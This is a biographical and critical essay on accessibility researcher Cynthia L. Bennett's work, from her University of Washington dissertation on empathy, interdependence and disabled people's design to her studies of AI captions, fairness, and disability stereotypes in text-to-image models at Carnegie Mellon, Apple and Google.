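# Cynthia L. Bennett: accessibility researcher, from the University of Washington to Google

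## Accessibility research and doctorate at the University of Washington, 2013–2020

Cynthia L. Bennett studies how technology, particularly artificial intelligence, affects disabled people. She earned her doctorate at the University of Washington in 2020 and now works at Google. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Companies now offer AI systems that describe photographs to blind people and generate images of disabled people on request. Developers usually judge how well such systems work by measuring accuracy or the number of tasks completed. Bennett's work matters to debates about AI because she disputes this standard. Many of her reasons come from her doctoral research on how designers treat disabled people and how blind and sighted people do everyday tasks together.

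Accessibility, or access, means that disabled people can use a product, place or service. A blind person may use a computer through a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. For a photograph, the screen reader reads out the alt text, a written description attached to the image, if someone has supplied it. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the most widely used technical standard for accessible websites, set out what developers should supply. In her doctoral dissertation, *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design*, Bennett (2020) observes that such standards treat access as a fixed state, which a product either has or lacks. She instead presents access as a process, the work that people keep doing so that a disabled person can take part.

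She took the second view from disability studies, the academic field that treats disability as a social and political matter and not only a medical one. In an interview with Adobe, the disabled design activist Liz Jackson said that a medical model ties disability to a person's body, while a social model holds that the surrounding world disables people. *Living Disability Theory* (Hofmann, Kasnitz and colleagues, 2020), which Bennett co-wrote, describes accessibility research as an effort to build a more inclusive world and disability studies as an effort to understand and elevate disabled people's experience. In her doctoral work, Bennett combines the two, with particular attention to ableism, or prejudice or discrimination against disabled people.

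### Early tools and internships

Bennett came to computing from psychology, in which she earned a bachelor's degree at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in 2011, according to her University of Washington profile. Richard Ladner, an accessibility researcher in Seattle, hired her before she was a graduate student, when she had no connection to the University of Washington. Bennett recalls in her acknowledgements that Ladner wanted his students to know disability from more than research, and expected them, for example, to take American Sign Language classes or attend activist conferences. Ladner has also argued that products will become accessible when more disabled people have the training and jobs to design them, and much of Bennett's dissertation is about the obstacles to this.

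Her first papers, from 2013 and 2014, describe tools for blind users. Her entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Cynthia L. Bennett*, lists DigiTaps, a method for entering numbers on a touchscreen without looking, and StopInfo, a service for blind bus riders. In another project, the team replaced the written labels on tactile graphics, which are raised-line diagrams read by touch, with QR codes that a blind reader could scan with a phone to hear the text. The StopInfo paper's title describes the service as supporting riders' "independence", a goal that Bennett would question four years later.

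Bennett then did internships at Microsoft Research, supervised by Ed Cutrell and Meredith Ringel Morris, who continued to advise her afterwards. She worked with them on a 2017 study of computer-generated captions for social media images, and on a simulated cane that let blind people explore virtual reality by touch and sound. She had six full papers at the 2018 CHI conference, the main annual meeting in HCI, five of them with Cutrell.

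Daniela Rosner and David Ribes chaired her dissertation committee. A National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship and a Microsoft Research Dissertation Grant funded the work, along with smaller awards from the university's Disability Studies Program. Although Microsoft helped fund the dissertation, she criticizes the company's Inclusive Design Toolkit, among other materials. The toolkit prompts designers to imagine having only one free arm.

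### The critique of empathy

Bennett's dissertation opens with the story of a vegetable peeler. OXO, a kitchenware company, tells customers that its founder, Sam Farber, created a peeler with a thick, comfortable handle because his wife struggled with the usual kind. Lecturers on accessibility like to tell this story, and Bennett had taught it herself. In 2018, Jackson published an interview with Farber's wife, Betsey, a retired architect with arthritis. She said that the idea for the handle had been hers, and told Jackson, "I will probably go down in history as having arthritis."

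Bennett admits that she had never thought to ask. The episode left her wondering how designers portray disabled people when they write about their own methods, and how design would change if the profession took disabled people's inventions seriously. DO-IT (2019), a University of Washington program that works to bring disabled people into computing, described the same motive when it announced a talk by her. It said that design and engineering materials often present disabled people narrowly as users of technology, although disabled people regularly contribute to both fields.

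She and Rosner took up the question about portrayal in *The Promise of Empathy* (2019), which became a chapter of her dissertation. Designers use "empathy" to mean the stage of a project when they try to understand users' lives. When the users are disabled, designers often simulate the disability by attempting a daily task in a blindfold or in gloves that dull the sense of touch. They may also write personas, invented characters who represent a type of user. Bennett and Rosner examined one published case of each method, both from the design firm IDEO.

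In 2015 Los Angeles County hired IDEO to help redesign its voting booth. According to IDEO, the team visited a blind electrical engineer who had written extensive reports on the failings of voting machines. The team's leader also wore a blindfold and tried to buy a train ticket and withdraw cash. IDEO's post doesn't name the engineer. Bennett found a fuller story in a post for the California Council of the Blind by Noel Runyan, a blind member of the project's advisory committee who had hosted the team at his house. The new design included a ballot box on every machine, so that people could vote without using their hands, but Runyan wrote that he had to press for it repeatedly and that representatives of the poll workers objected.

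The other case is Adapt-o-Pack, a card game that IDEO prototyped to help employers and designers imagine accessible workplaces. A player draws a persona, such as Donella, who has Down syndrome, and a livelihood, such as farming, and then invents adaptations that would let the persona do that work. IDEO's researchers had visited Rajendra, a farmer in Nepal with chronic pain and limited mobility, who had widened the paths between his crops so he could get around. The farming card shows a generic farm and a list of chores but not Rajendra's paths, so players try to solve a problem that a disabled farmer had already solved.

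Bennett describes three "displacements", ways that efforts to get closer to disabled people push them out. One is denying the authority of disabled experience. IDEO's team had an expert with them and had his reports, but still used a blindfold to try to learn more. Wearing a blindfold for an hour teaches someone what it is like to lose sight suddenly, but nothing about the techniques blind people use to buy train tickets.

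Another displacement is treating the disabled user as a spectacle. Bennett draws on Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American literature, who analyzed a letter in which a white opponent of slavery imagined his own family enslaved. In Hartman's reading, the writer's imagined suffering obscures the enslaved people. Bennett sees a milder version in IDEO's account of Rajendra, which valued his ingenuity for its effect on his visitors. The last displacement is portraying designers as nondisabled and disabled people as nondesigners. IDEO praised its game for getting players to think outside their own experience, which assumes that no player is disabled.

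Two blog posts are weak evidence about a profession, and Bennett presents the chapter as an interpretive essay, not a survey. Readers cannot tell from the posts, which contain what IDEO chose to publish, whether the blindfold misled anyone, and the voting machine turned out well, with speech output, adjustable text and a tilting screen. Bennett acknowledges this. Her complaint is about credit and authority, and on those points the comparison with Runyan's account is hard to rebut. For the stronger claim that simulation reinforces negative stereotypes, she relies on research by others, including the psychologists Michelle Nario-Redmond and Arielle Silverman.

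Some HCI researchers defend empathy. Peter Wright and John McCarthy, whose 2008 paper Bennett discusses, understood it as a commitment to relationships with users, and asked designers to keep checking its ethics. Motahar, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Building “Design Empathy” among HCI Students for People with Disabilities*, cite Bennett and Rosner but still call empathy a crucial step. They propose teaching it through a curated set of disabled people's public social media posts. This partly answers the objection about authority, since students would learn from people who live with a disability. It does less to close the divide between designers and disabled people, because the students do the designing, drawing on disabled people's experiences through posts that a curator selects.

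### Biographical prototypes

Designers may overlook what disabled people make, and *Biographical Prototypes* (Bennett, Peil and Rosner, 2019) tried to remedy this by showing those things to designers. Designers normally build a prototype to get comments on a future product, but a biographical prototype is an object that represents something a disabled person has already invented, altered or put to a new use, together with that person's own account of it.

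Bennett began by interviewing four people with different disabilities over four months of 2018. She met them in their own spaces, where they could show her the objects they talked about, and she avoided the word "design" in case they thought their stories did not qualify. She also asked about attempts that had failed. The team made 14 sample prototypes based on the interviews and two published stories. One was a set of embroidery hoops illustrating how Nikki, who uses a wheelchair, learned to embroider with one hand. Nikki's teacher held the hoop in one hand and stitched with the other. Nikki sat on a wooden hoop to keep it still, and broke it. A plastic hoop did not break, but Nikki sometimes stitched it to the seat cushion. Nikki finally succeeded by balancing a much smaller hoop between torso and wheelchair arm.

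The team then held three workshops of about four hours each at Seattle's downtown public library, with 27 disabled participants in all. Participants handled the samples, worked in groups of two or three to build a prototype of something they had "made work" in their own lives, and discussed whether the result counted as design. Alex, who is Deaf and uses a feeding tube, modeled a pump they had built from a water bottle and a syringe while waiting for an insurer to fund a real one. Karen, who is blind, modeled a garden where she had laid alternate paths in brick and stone so she could tell similar species of lavender apart.

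Preparing the workshops changed how Bennett thought about research. When one participant asked what chairs the library had, Bennett forwarded photographs from the library, then explained that she was blind and that any request would need to describe the chair in words. She found this uncomfortable because she knew of no researchers who disclosed their disabilities to participants. Her training was based on the assumption that participants have access needs and researchers meet them.

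Several things went wrong, and Bennett's account of them is the most useful part of the study. Participants needed longer than the team had expected to examine the objects and read the cards, and some could not easily move around the room, so facilitators began passing the prototypes from hand to hand. Six participants struggled to think of a story to tell. One of them, Genevieve, looked at the samples and felt that everybody else could do everything right. Bennett went through Nikki's broken hoop with her, and Genevieve began to talk about the braille labels she makes for her appliances.

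Bennett had asked her interviewees about failures, but she asked the workshop groups for something they had made work, and they mostly described successes. Trinh, who has a spinal cord injury, said she tells people how she went from a wheelchair to crutches but leaves out her chronic illness. Parker wrote afterwards that their story had omitted the pain and loneliness that came before the victory. Bennett later conceded that her prompt had glorified solutions and hidden the labor that never led to one.

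Other participants objected to the purpose of the exercise. Carrie, who had modeled the stool she uses as a low cooking surface, said of being a designer, "That feels like a job title I don't want." She wanted someone else to do the designing while she benefited from it. She added that the group had talked about small individual fixes but not the systems that made them necessary. Andrea, who films disability rights campaigns and has low vision, had modeled a camera with a fold-out screen, but pointed out that she had no power to make a manufacturer build one.

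Bennett accepts the serious objection that praising disabled people's ingenuity can imply that they ought to go on being ingenious. The workshops show that participants had plenty of inventions to describe and that people rarely asked about them. But the study did not follow any designers back to their jobs, so it does not show that hearing these stories would change how professional designers work.

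### Interdependence and the work of access

Bennett wanted to recognize disabled people's work without recruiting them into a profession, so she turned to interdependence, a frame she had already introduced to accessibility research with Erin Brady and Stacy Branham in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018). It treats access as something disabled and nondisabled people produce together. Under the older ideal of independence, people tend to credit a device and see the disabled person as someone who receives help.

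Bennett sets out much of the strong case for independence. American disability activists of the 1960s and 1970s demanded it at a time when institutions confined many disabled people and decided how they lived. They meant the right to make one's own choices, which is compatible with having help. Interdependence can also be a burden, as when a person wants someone's company but comes to need their assistance. When California cut off power during the 2019 wildfires, activists raised money for generators and air purifiers for disabled people whose lives depended on them. Stacey Milbern, one of the organizers, deplored the romantic talk about mutual aid that followed, because it excused public institutions from responsibility. Bennett came to think that her own 2018 paper read as "very utopian". Her criticism is strongest against the narrow idea of independence as finishing a task with no one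 else involved, and it does not count against wanting to choose when to ask for help.

Her corrective came from fieldwork at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. She and her mentor there, Alex Taylor, accompanied three pairs of companions on everyday outings for about three hours each and filmed them. The two people in each pair had different degrees of sight. The researchers then reviewed the video turn by turn, noting words, gestures and pauses.

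One recording shows Joseph, who is blind, and Gwen, his sighted guide and friend, returning a trolley to a church after using it to move tables. Gwen opens a door and asks Joseph to go straight ahead. When she says "leaning to the right", he has to ask whether he is leaning or should be. They swivel the trolley together, with Gwen pulling and Joseph pushing. She lets go to deal with a door and asks him to keep the load steady. By now they have loaded more tables and are wheeling the trolley back outside, for no reason. Joseph asks where they are going with it. Gwen laughs and says that the trolley goes in the corner.

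Bennett sees access being made and remade every few seconds, through a question about an ambiguous phrase or a pause at a door. She calls these small adjustments "mundane attunements". If access were treated as a fixed state, Joseph would count as having it simply because he had a guide. Joseph and his guide both make these adjustments, though Bennett judges the work to be unevenly divided, and Joseph is the one who exposes the mistake, by asking a question.

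She also points out that Gwen looks at the room, decides what matters in it, and turns it into brief commands. Joseph can act on the commands, but nobody asks what he can hear or feel, so he takes part on a sighted person's terms. Bennett calls this "non-innocent authorization," in which one person enables another to act and, in doing so, decides whose way of sensing counts. She therefore argues that the work of access can itself be ableist, even between friends trying to treat each other well.

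The attunements are visible in the transcript, but the ableism is Bennett's inference. Joseph does not voice it, and he laughs along with Gwen. Bennett acknowledges that the arrangement was efficient and that the pair chose it. A blind person may also want brisk instructions from a guide when there is a loaded trolley between them. Another pair, William and Emily, who both have impaired vision, gives her reading some support. They find their way out of a pharmacy with Emily's guide dog, passing the lead back and forth, and when the dog stops at a door that does not open automatically, William steps around and opens it. Their example shows that a sighted person need not always direct the work. But three pairs, all close before filming began, are too few to show how common either pattern is.

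The dissertation ends with a proposal to "center access", a phrase Bennett credits to the movement teacher Jess Dene Schlesinger. Designers would begin with the people whose needs usually go unmet, as when the slowest marchers set the pace of a protest. Everyone present, including the organizers, would state their access needs and keep revising the arrangements as they discovered mistakes. Bennett calls this a starting point. Her workshops had used an early version, but she did not test the proposal on a design team.

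In *The Care Work of Access*, Bennett, Rosner and Taylor (2020) used the same recordings to examine AI. They imagined a blind person out for a stroll with a friend, using a navigation aid that warns of the friend as a passerby on the left and suggests a quicker route. The system might detect the friend and compute the route correctly but still misunderstand what the walker is doing. They suggested systems that a user trains on the spot. In one recording, William's guide Jason taps a ball before throwing it. William could ask Jason to repeat the tap until the software learned to treat it as a signal. Existing research on machine learning from a few examples makes this plausible, but they built no such system and left open how to evaluate software whose goals emerge only as people use it.

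Bennett and colleagues are also wary of "debiasing", or removing unfair patterns from an AI system's data and outputs. The word suggests that a neutral system is possible, but they think any system that assists people favors some ways of sensing and acting over others. This seems right, though a system can be less skewed without being neutral, and we can learn little about what debiasing achieves from recordings of three pairs. They conclude that developers should decline to use AI where the access it offers would reinforce existing inequities. Bennett had addressed the related question of fairness a year earlier, in a 2019 paper with Os Keyes.

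## The case against fairness as the goal, and research at Carnegie Mellon and Apple, 2019–2022

Bennett and Keyes's case against fairness rests partly on a finding from Bennett's earlier work at Microsoft that blind people often believe incorrect automatic captions. Researchers usually tested captioning software by asking sighted people to compare a caption with its picture. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied blind people, who could not make that comparison.

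### Trust in automatic captions

The team first watched six blind Twitter users read 14 tweets with captions by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged her followers to disprove the claim that America's best days were over. The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the software captioned it as a man doing a skateboard trick at night and marked the caption as uncertain. One woman said she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter to check a photo before sharing it. She made sense of this caption by imagining the skateboarder as an older man, and said she would probably have retweeted the tweet.

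In the second part, 100 blind and visually impaired people rated captions for ten tweets online. Some saw captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others saw ones that stressed the chance of being wrong. When a caption did not fit its tweet, people who saw the negative wording trusted it less (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale). Giving the odds in words rather than percentages made no difference.

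These effects are small, and the negative wording also led people to rate captions that fit their tweets as more helpful, even though some of those captions were wrong, a drawback the paper does not discuss. One described two otters as a bear. The software marked this guess as unsure, but the tweet was about wildlife photos, so it gave a blind reader no further reason for doubt. The wording also depends on the software's confidence score, which was 98% when it misidentified an alligator on a golf course as a horse.

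### Fairness and justice

In *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), Bennett and Keyes ask what AI does to disabled people even when it works as its developers intend. They use a definition of fairness from statistics, under which a system is fair if it gives the same outcome to similar cases that differ only in disability. Hiring software would be unfair if it ranked two equally qualified applicants differently because one was disabled. Developers usually respond by collecting more representative data and improving how the system handles unusual cases. Bennett and Keyes think this is better than doing nothing but consider it "highly dangerous" to make fairness the center of the debate about AI and disability.

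Bennett and Keyes draw four objections from Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of data ethics. First, people who pursue fairness try to raise the position of the disadvantaged without saying what will happen to the privileges of the powerful. Second, they need well-defined traits to determine which cases a system should compare. Disability fits this badly, because it takes so many forms and people choose when to disclose it. Third, fairness efforts tend to address one identity at a time, although a disabled Black woman may face discrimination that separate checks for race, gender and disability would miss. Fourth, these efforts concentrate on particular goods, such as jobs, although the standards that work against disabled people affect every part of life.

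Bennett and Keyes test these objections on two uses of computer vision, software that analyzes images. In one, researchers try to diagnose autism earlier by analyzing children's facial expressions and repetitive behavior. They train the software on data from children already diagnosed, and existing diagnoses are skewed by gender, race and class. The software might fail to identify an autistic girl who does not behave like the white boys in its data, and so shut her out of support. A developer concerned with fairness would add data from more girls and children of color.

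Bennett and Keyes argue that better data would not solve the larger problem. Psychiatrists already decide who counts as autistic, and the software would add technical authority to their judgment while giving patients even less say. The label can also bring harm, and they point to damaging therapies meant to change autistic children's behavior and to murders of autistic children that people have excused as mercy killings. They question whether an earlier diagnosis is always better.

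The example shows that equal accuracy cannot settle whether a tool should exist, because software that diagnosed every group of children equally well would still attach a label with serious consequences. But Bennett and Keyes do not show that those consequences outweigh the benefits. They count the loss of support for a child without a diagnosis as a harm and diagnosis itself as a possible harm, and never weigh one against the other. They also give no evidence that faster diagnosis would lead to more abuse.

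Their other case is software that describes the world to blind people. Developers have built object recognition largely around white, Western, middle-class life, so it often fails on household goods from poorer or non-Western homes. More varied data would help, but Bennett and Keyes worry that it would also improve the technology for surveillance, including by police. People who objected might be shamed for opposing something that helps blind people.

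They also worry about who does the interpreting. A person using a white cane works out what the cane has touched, while a camera app gives them a conclusion, and people tend to defer to it. The caption study they cite supports this, but it also found that different wording made people a little more skeptical, so better design can reduce the problem. Their surveillance argument is more speculative, since they do not trace any assistive product into police work. They also do not report what blind users think of the trade-off, which Bennett asked about in 2021.

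Bennett and Keyes use "justice" to mean repairing past harm and changing the structures that cause it. They want developers to ask who gains power from a system, to center the work on disabled people who face several kinds of discrimination, and to be willing to withhold a system. This approach is useful before a project begins, but it doesn't settle what to do when disabled people disagree, or how much risk should stop a helpful tool. A developer who had decided to build a captioning app would still need something like a fairness test to find out whom it served badly.

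### Legal duties and later work

The law gives developers firmer instructions. Binns and Kirkham (2021) examine UK law in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everybody can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the organization can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The person complaining does not have to explain why the rule has that effect, which matters when nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision.

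Disabled people are also entitled to reasonable adjustments, so identical treatment is not always enough. An employer might have to give a disabled applicant extra time on an automated test, for example. This idea of fairness is broader than the one Bennett and Keyes criticize and escapes some of their objections, but it has its own difficulties. Equality law may in practice require a system to take account of someone's disability, while data protection law restricts the use of that information. Enforcement depends largely on individuals willing to risk the costs of going to court. A court could also find that an autism test does not discriminate without deciding whether early diagnosis is good for children.

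Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, share Bennett and Keyes's concern with power. "Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, and "cripping" AI means questioning developers' reliance on the idea of a normal body or mind. Tang and colleagues also want developers to treat disabled people's knowledge as authoritative and to recognize the work they do to make technology usable. Some of their advice is more concrete than anything in the 2019 paper, such as judging sign language software by how deaf people actually sign rather than by comparison with hearing interpreters. Like Bennett and Keyes, they offer a framework rather than a method, so developers must still decide which harms are serious enough to stop a project.

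### Race, gender and disability in image descriptions

Bennett was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2020 to May 2022, according to *Cynthia Bennett*, her profile in the online staff directory The Org. She also worked as a researcher at Apple during this period, and Jeffrey Bigham supervised her in both posts. AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2021), which announced an interview with her that April, described her aim as "accessible and justice-oriented applications of technology."

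She explained her interest in AI on The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology. She said that people who warned about biased AI seldom considered disabled people, while accessibility researchers were quickly adopting AI to provide access. Both problems arise when software describes a photograph of a person. Few people write alt text, so automatic descriptions could make many more images accessible to blind people. But she argued that if the software relies on crude categories of race and gender, developers spread those categories "with the excuse of providing an accessible solution."

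For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users with a stake in both sides of the question. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of color, and 11 were transgender or nonbinary; three belonged to both groups. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, and 13 said it had affected them badly. Transgender and nonbinary participants were much more likely to say so.

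Participants wanted to know what other people looked like, particularly when a conversation turned to identity. Sophie, who is Indian, heard a coworker complain that as a Black woman she earned less than a male colleague. Sophie had not known that the coworker was Black, and regretted missing conversations they might have had earlier. Yet only three participants regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities when they described their photos. The others mostly left these details out because they assumed their friends already knew. Some also feared that a rule requiring such details would pressure minorities to disclose more than they wanted.

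Of the 25 participants, 24 agreed that a describer who cannot ask the person in the picture should report visible details, such as skin tone, hairstyle or a cane, and avoid guessing at an identity. For example, the describer could write "a person with darker skin" instead of "a Black person", which might be wrong. This rule has drawbacks. Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who cannot perceive color. Two participants thought that sighted describers who make assumptions about a person's identity should share them, since blind readers otherwise receive less information.

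Some participants had already tried software like Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that estimates the age and gender of people in photos. For Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, its estimate was sometimes a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man. When asked about future software that would describe race, gender and disability, six participants wanted companies to release it and improve it over time. Nine wanted companies to deal with the risks first, and ten doubted that it was a suitable use of AI at all.

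The people who most need automatic descriptions are the least able to check them. Parker said, "I favor something rather than nothing", even if the software got some people's identities wrong. Yvonne feared that biased descriptions would shape how blind people thought of others, because they could not see to correct the impression. Another participant, Taylor, pointed out that two people can look the same and differ in gender, race and disability. Taylor's point is a stronger argument against relying on fairness than either case in the 2019 paper, because even if developers make software equally accurate for men and women, more data will not help it detect an identity that a photograph does not show.

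On the podcast, Bennett said that participants had "overwhelmingly" opposed automatic descriptions of race and gender. This somewhat oversimplifies the result. Nineteen of the 25 opposed an immediate release, but nine of them hoped for a later one, and most participants were excited about getting more information. Bennett had recruited participants through activist groups, and the interviewers raised examples of AI bias with anyone who had not mentioned it. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about blind people in general, although 15 participants brought up bias unprompted.

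Bennett and her coauthors advise against deploying software that describes people's appearance. They prefer tools that help humans write descriptions, for example by asking what the writer knows about the person or by pointing to a public profile that the person wrote. This would respect the people in the pictures, but it relies on others to write descriptions, which they mostly fail to do. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) complements the interviews by studying organizations. It compares Facebook's policies for automatic alt text with the way museums decide what to say about people in images.

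### Sidewalk robots and accessible research

Pedestrians have as little say over delivery robots as people in photographs may have over software that describes them. For *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021), Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues interviewed 24 people, including disabled activists, city officials and company employees, about robots, rental bikes and rental scooters. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites their study for cases in which robots blocked a curb cut, the small ramp between road and sidewalk, and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street. That wheelchair user need not be a customer, so a company could serve its disabled customers fairly and still cause the harm. Amazon and FedEx had meanwhile led model state legislation that gave delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon University researchers later built on the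 study in *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic*, looking for ways robots could help, such as warning wheelchair users about blocked paths.

Bennett had found in her doctoral workshops that researchers rarely plan for disabled colleagues, and she returned to this problem in *Anticipate and Adjust* (2022). She, Kelly Mack, Jennifer Mankoff and others interviewed 17 accessibility experts who conducted research or organized communities. In a summary on Make4all, a research group's website, the team recommends planning for both researchers' and participants' access at every stage of a study, including access to its communication, materials, timing and physical space.

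### Scoring descriptions in context

If developers do automate image descriptions, they need a way to tell good ones from bad. Many use CLIPScore, which relies on an AI model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. The closer the numbers for a description are to those for its picture, the higher the score, so nobody has to write a reference description for comparison. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) show in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* that CLIPScore doesn't account for the article in which a picture appears. In their example, a photograph shows a park with a gazebo in the center and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's shape and roof suits a Wikipedia article on gazebos but is little use in an article on sculpture, yet it gets the same score in both.

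To test whether this matters to readers, the team asked sighted people to describe 18 images, each of which appeared in several Wikipedia articles. Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions. A description's relevance to the article predicted their overall ratings about as well as how easily they could imagine the picture did. CLIPScore distinguished descriptions that belonged to a picture from those that didn't, but its correlation with these readers' ratings was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team then changed the formula to reward descriptions that fit the article and captured what the picture added to it, which raised the correlation to 0.20.

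That is an improvement, but the new score still predicts little of what blind readers value. Length may be part of the reason, since the blind raters preferred longer descriptions, contrary to popular guidelines, and the model behind CLIPScore cuts off long texts. Results from sixteen raters and one website don't establish what blind people want everywhere, but the gazebo example shows that an accurate description can be useless. The paper lists Bennett as a researcher at Google, which she joined in September 2022.

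## Research at Google on how AI depicts disabled people and how companies check for it

Bennett joined Google in September 2022, when text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, were just reaching the public. Unlike the photo-description software she had studied at Carnegie Mellon, these models invent the people they depict. Their picture of "a person with a disability" is based on the images associated with those words in their training data.

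At Google, Bennett joined the Responsible AI organization, according to the biography for her talk *Toward Accessible and Disability Representative Gen AI*. Responsible AI is the company practice of finding and reducing harms from AI systems through principles, tests and launch reviews. Her main collaborators there have been Shaun Kane, an accessibility researcher, and Remi Denton, Rida Qadri and Renee Shelby, who study the harms of AI. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), she, Qadri, Shelby and Denton asked South Asians to judge how image models depicted their cultures. Bennett, Denton and Qadri soon applied the same method to disability.

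### Disabled people judge the pictures

Kelly Avery Mack, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who had worked with Bennett on *Anticipate and Adjust*, led *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (2024). Her collaborators at Google were Bennett, Denton, Kane and Qadri, according to CREATE, an accessibility research center at the university. The team held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Participants looked at pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Davis's summary of the study in *Understanding bias in text-to-image AI models*. The last two models came out in 2022.

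When asked only for a person with a disability, the models mostly drew white, masculine-looking people in wheelchairs. Some pictures left out the person's face or showed little besides the wheelchair, hence the complaint in the paper's title. The models also stereotyped other disabilities. A prompt for blind parents with children produced a family in which everyone wore sunglasses, as if the children were blind too. Prompts about mental illness produced faceless figures and decaying features, like images from a horror film. A prompt about bipolar disorder produced no image because it was blocked under a content policy.

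Participants identified 17 stereotypes. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later separated those that can appear in a single picture, such as superhero imagery, from those that appear only across a set. One picture of a wheelchair user is fine, but a model that shows a wheelchair for nearly every prompt about disability leaves out most disabled people, and a developer who reviews its pictures one at a time will miss this.

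Participants generally wanted to see disabled people cooking, raising children or playing sports. They had competing ideas about how to show disabilities that often have no visible sign, such as autism and chronic illness. One suggestion was to attach text naming the disability, and another was to show behavior associated with it. Text lets the person look ordinary, but if someone copies the picture without the text, nothing identifies the disability. Behavior stays in the picture, but a model that always shows autism through the same few gestures only replaces one archetype with another. The team treats such differences as tradeoffs for people who design tests of these models.

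Participants also objected to having to keep rewording prompts to get a reasonable variety of people. They proposed that image generators show several varied pictures for each prompt, and display the prompt alongside them so that viewers could tell whether the user had asked for a wheelchair.

Discussions among 25 people are a good way to find types of errors, including ones nondisabled developers would overlook, but they cannot establish how often each error occurs. Companies have since replaced the models these participants judged.

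### Rewording the prompt

In community studies of image models, researchers often choose the prompts and participants react to the results. Bennett, Kane and Harrington instead let 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs write and edit prompts in their own words, on topics they preferred. They published the study, *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, in November 2025 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and algorithms.

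Editing the prompts largely failed to improve the pictures. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) summarize the problems in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*: wheelchairs kept appearing, some conditions never appeared, and pictures of people with several identities left some of them out. Participants also saw stereotypes that combined disability with race and class, which Bennett and her coauthors say earlier research had not discussed.

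This weakens one defense a company could offer, that a user who dislikes a picture can ask for a better one. Other wording might still work, and an expert might have done better, but most people who want a picture for a poster are not experts either. Each participant chose different topics, which made the study realistic but also hard for another team to repeat on later models. Bennett and her coauthors therefore sorted the participants' vocabulary into categories that others can use to build larger tests.

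Bennett also contributed to *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (2025), in which Eddie Ungless and others used surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary people to classify the ways language models' responses can harm them.

### Newer models

Lichtenberg and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in July 2026. They wrote 352 prompts and had each of 17 models produce 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 119,680. The models included Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, both from 2025. Some prompts named only a disability, while others added a place, an activity, or the person's age, race or gender. When prompts used "disabled" or "mobility impaired", wheelchairs predominated in every model's pictures.

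Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in pictures of "disabled" people as in pictures from prompts that mentioned no disability, and young white women about a third as often. Some of this difference is realistic, because disability becomes more common with age. Drawing mostly wheelchairs for "disabled" is harder to justify, because it leaves out cognitive disabilities, which affect 13.8% of US adults, compared with 12.2% for mobility disabilities, according to figures the researchers quote.

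The researchers also used CLIPScore to measure how closely each picture matched a description of the disability. Bennett and Elisa Kreiss had found in 2022 that CLIPScore was a very poor guide to blind readers' opinions of image descriptions. Pictures with wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest, and the wheelchair pictures were also the least varied. A developer who tuned a model to raise its CLIPScore could therefore make its pictures more stereotyped while believing they had improved.

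Because of this scale, the team relied on an AI model rather than disabled people to judge the pictures. The model wrote captions and guessed the race, gender and age of the people shown, a use of AI that many of Bennett's interviewees had distrusted in 2021. The team also excluded cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see. The finding about wheelchairs is probably still sound, since software can recognize a wheelchair fairly easily. Disabled people also scored lower on how warm and competent they looked, but those scores are less reliable because they depend on an AI model's associations with those words.

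Smaller studies show the same general pattern. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses automatic and human evaluation and describes persistent imbalances in images from Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. For UCLA's *What does disability look like to a machine* (2026), a writer informally tried ChatGPT, Gemini and the newer Nano Banana 2, starting a new chat each time, and found that the disabilities depicted were still overwhelmingly visible and physical.

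### Attempts at a remedy

Mack and colleagues tested whether people could learn to reject stereotyped AI pictures of disabled people. They asked 103 participants to imagine preparing a presentation about disability and to rate ten DALL-E 3 pictures, eight of which contained stereotypes. Some participants then read a one-page guide to four kinds of stereotype: pity, extraordinary powers or appearances, medical settings, and wrongly drawn or overemphasized assistive devices. Others saw an AI model's comments on each picture, received both the guide and the comments, or received neither. Everyone then rated pictures again.

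The guide made people significantly less likely to use stereotyped pictures, but the researchers do not claim the same effect for the AI comments. Some participants were willing to use a stereotype to make sure the person in the picture would "look" disabled. In a second study, ten people tried a working image generator with both the guide and the AI comments. Some of them recognized a stereotype but struggled to write a prompt that removed it, much as Bennett's 21 participants had.

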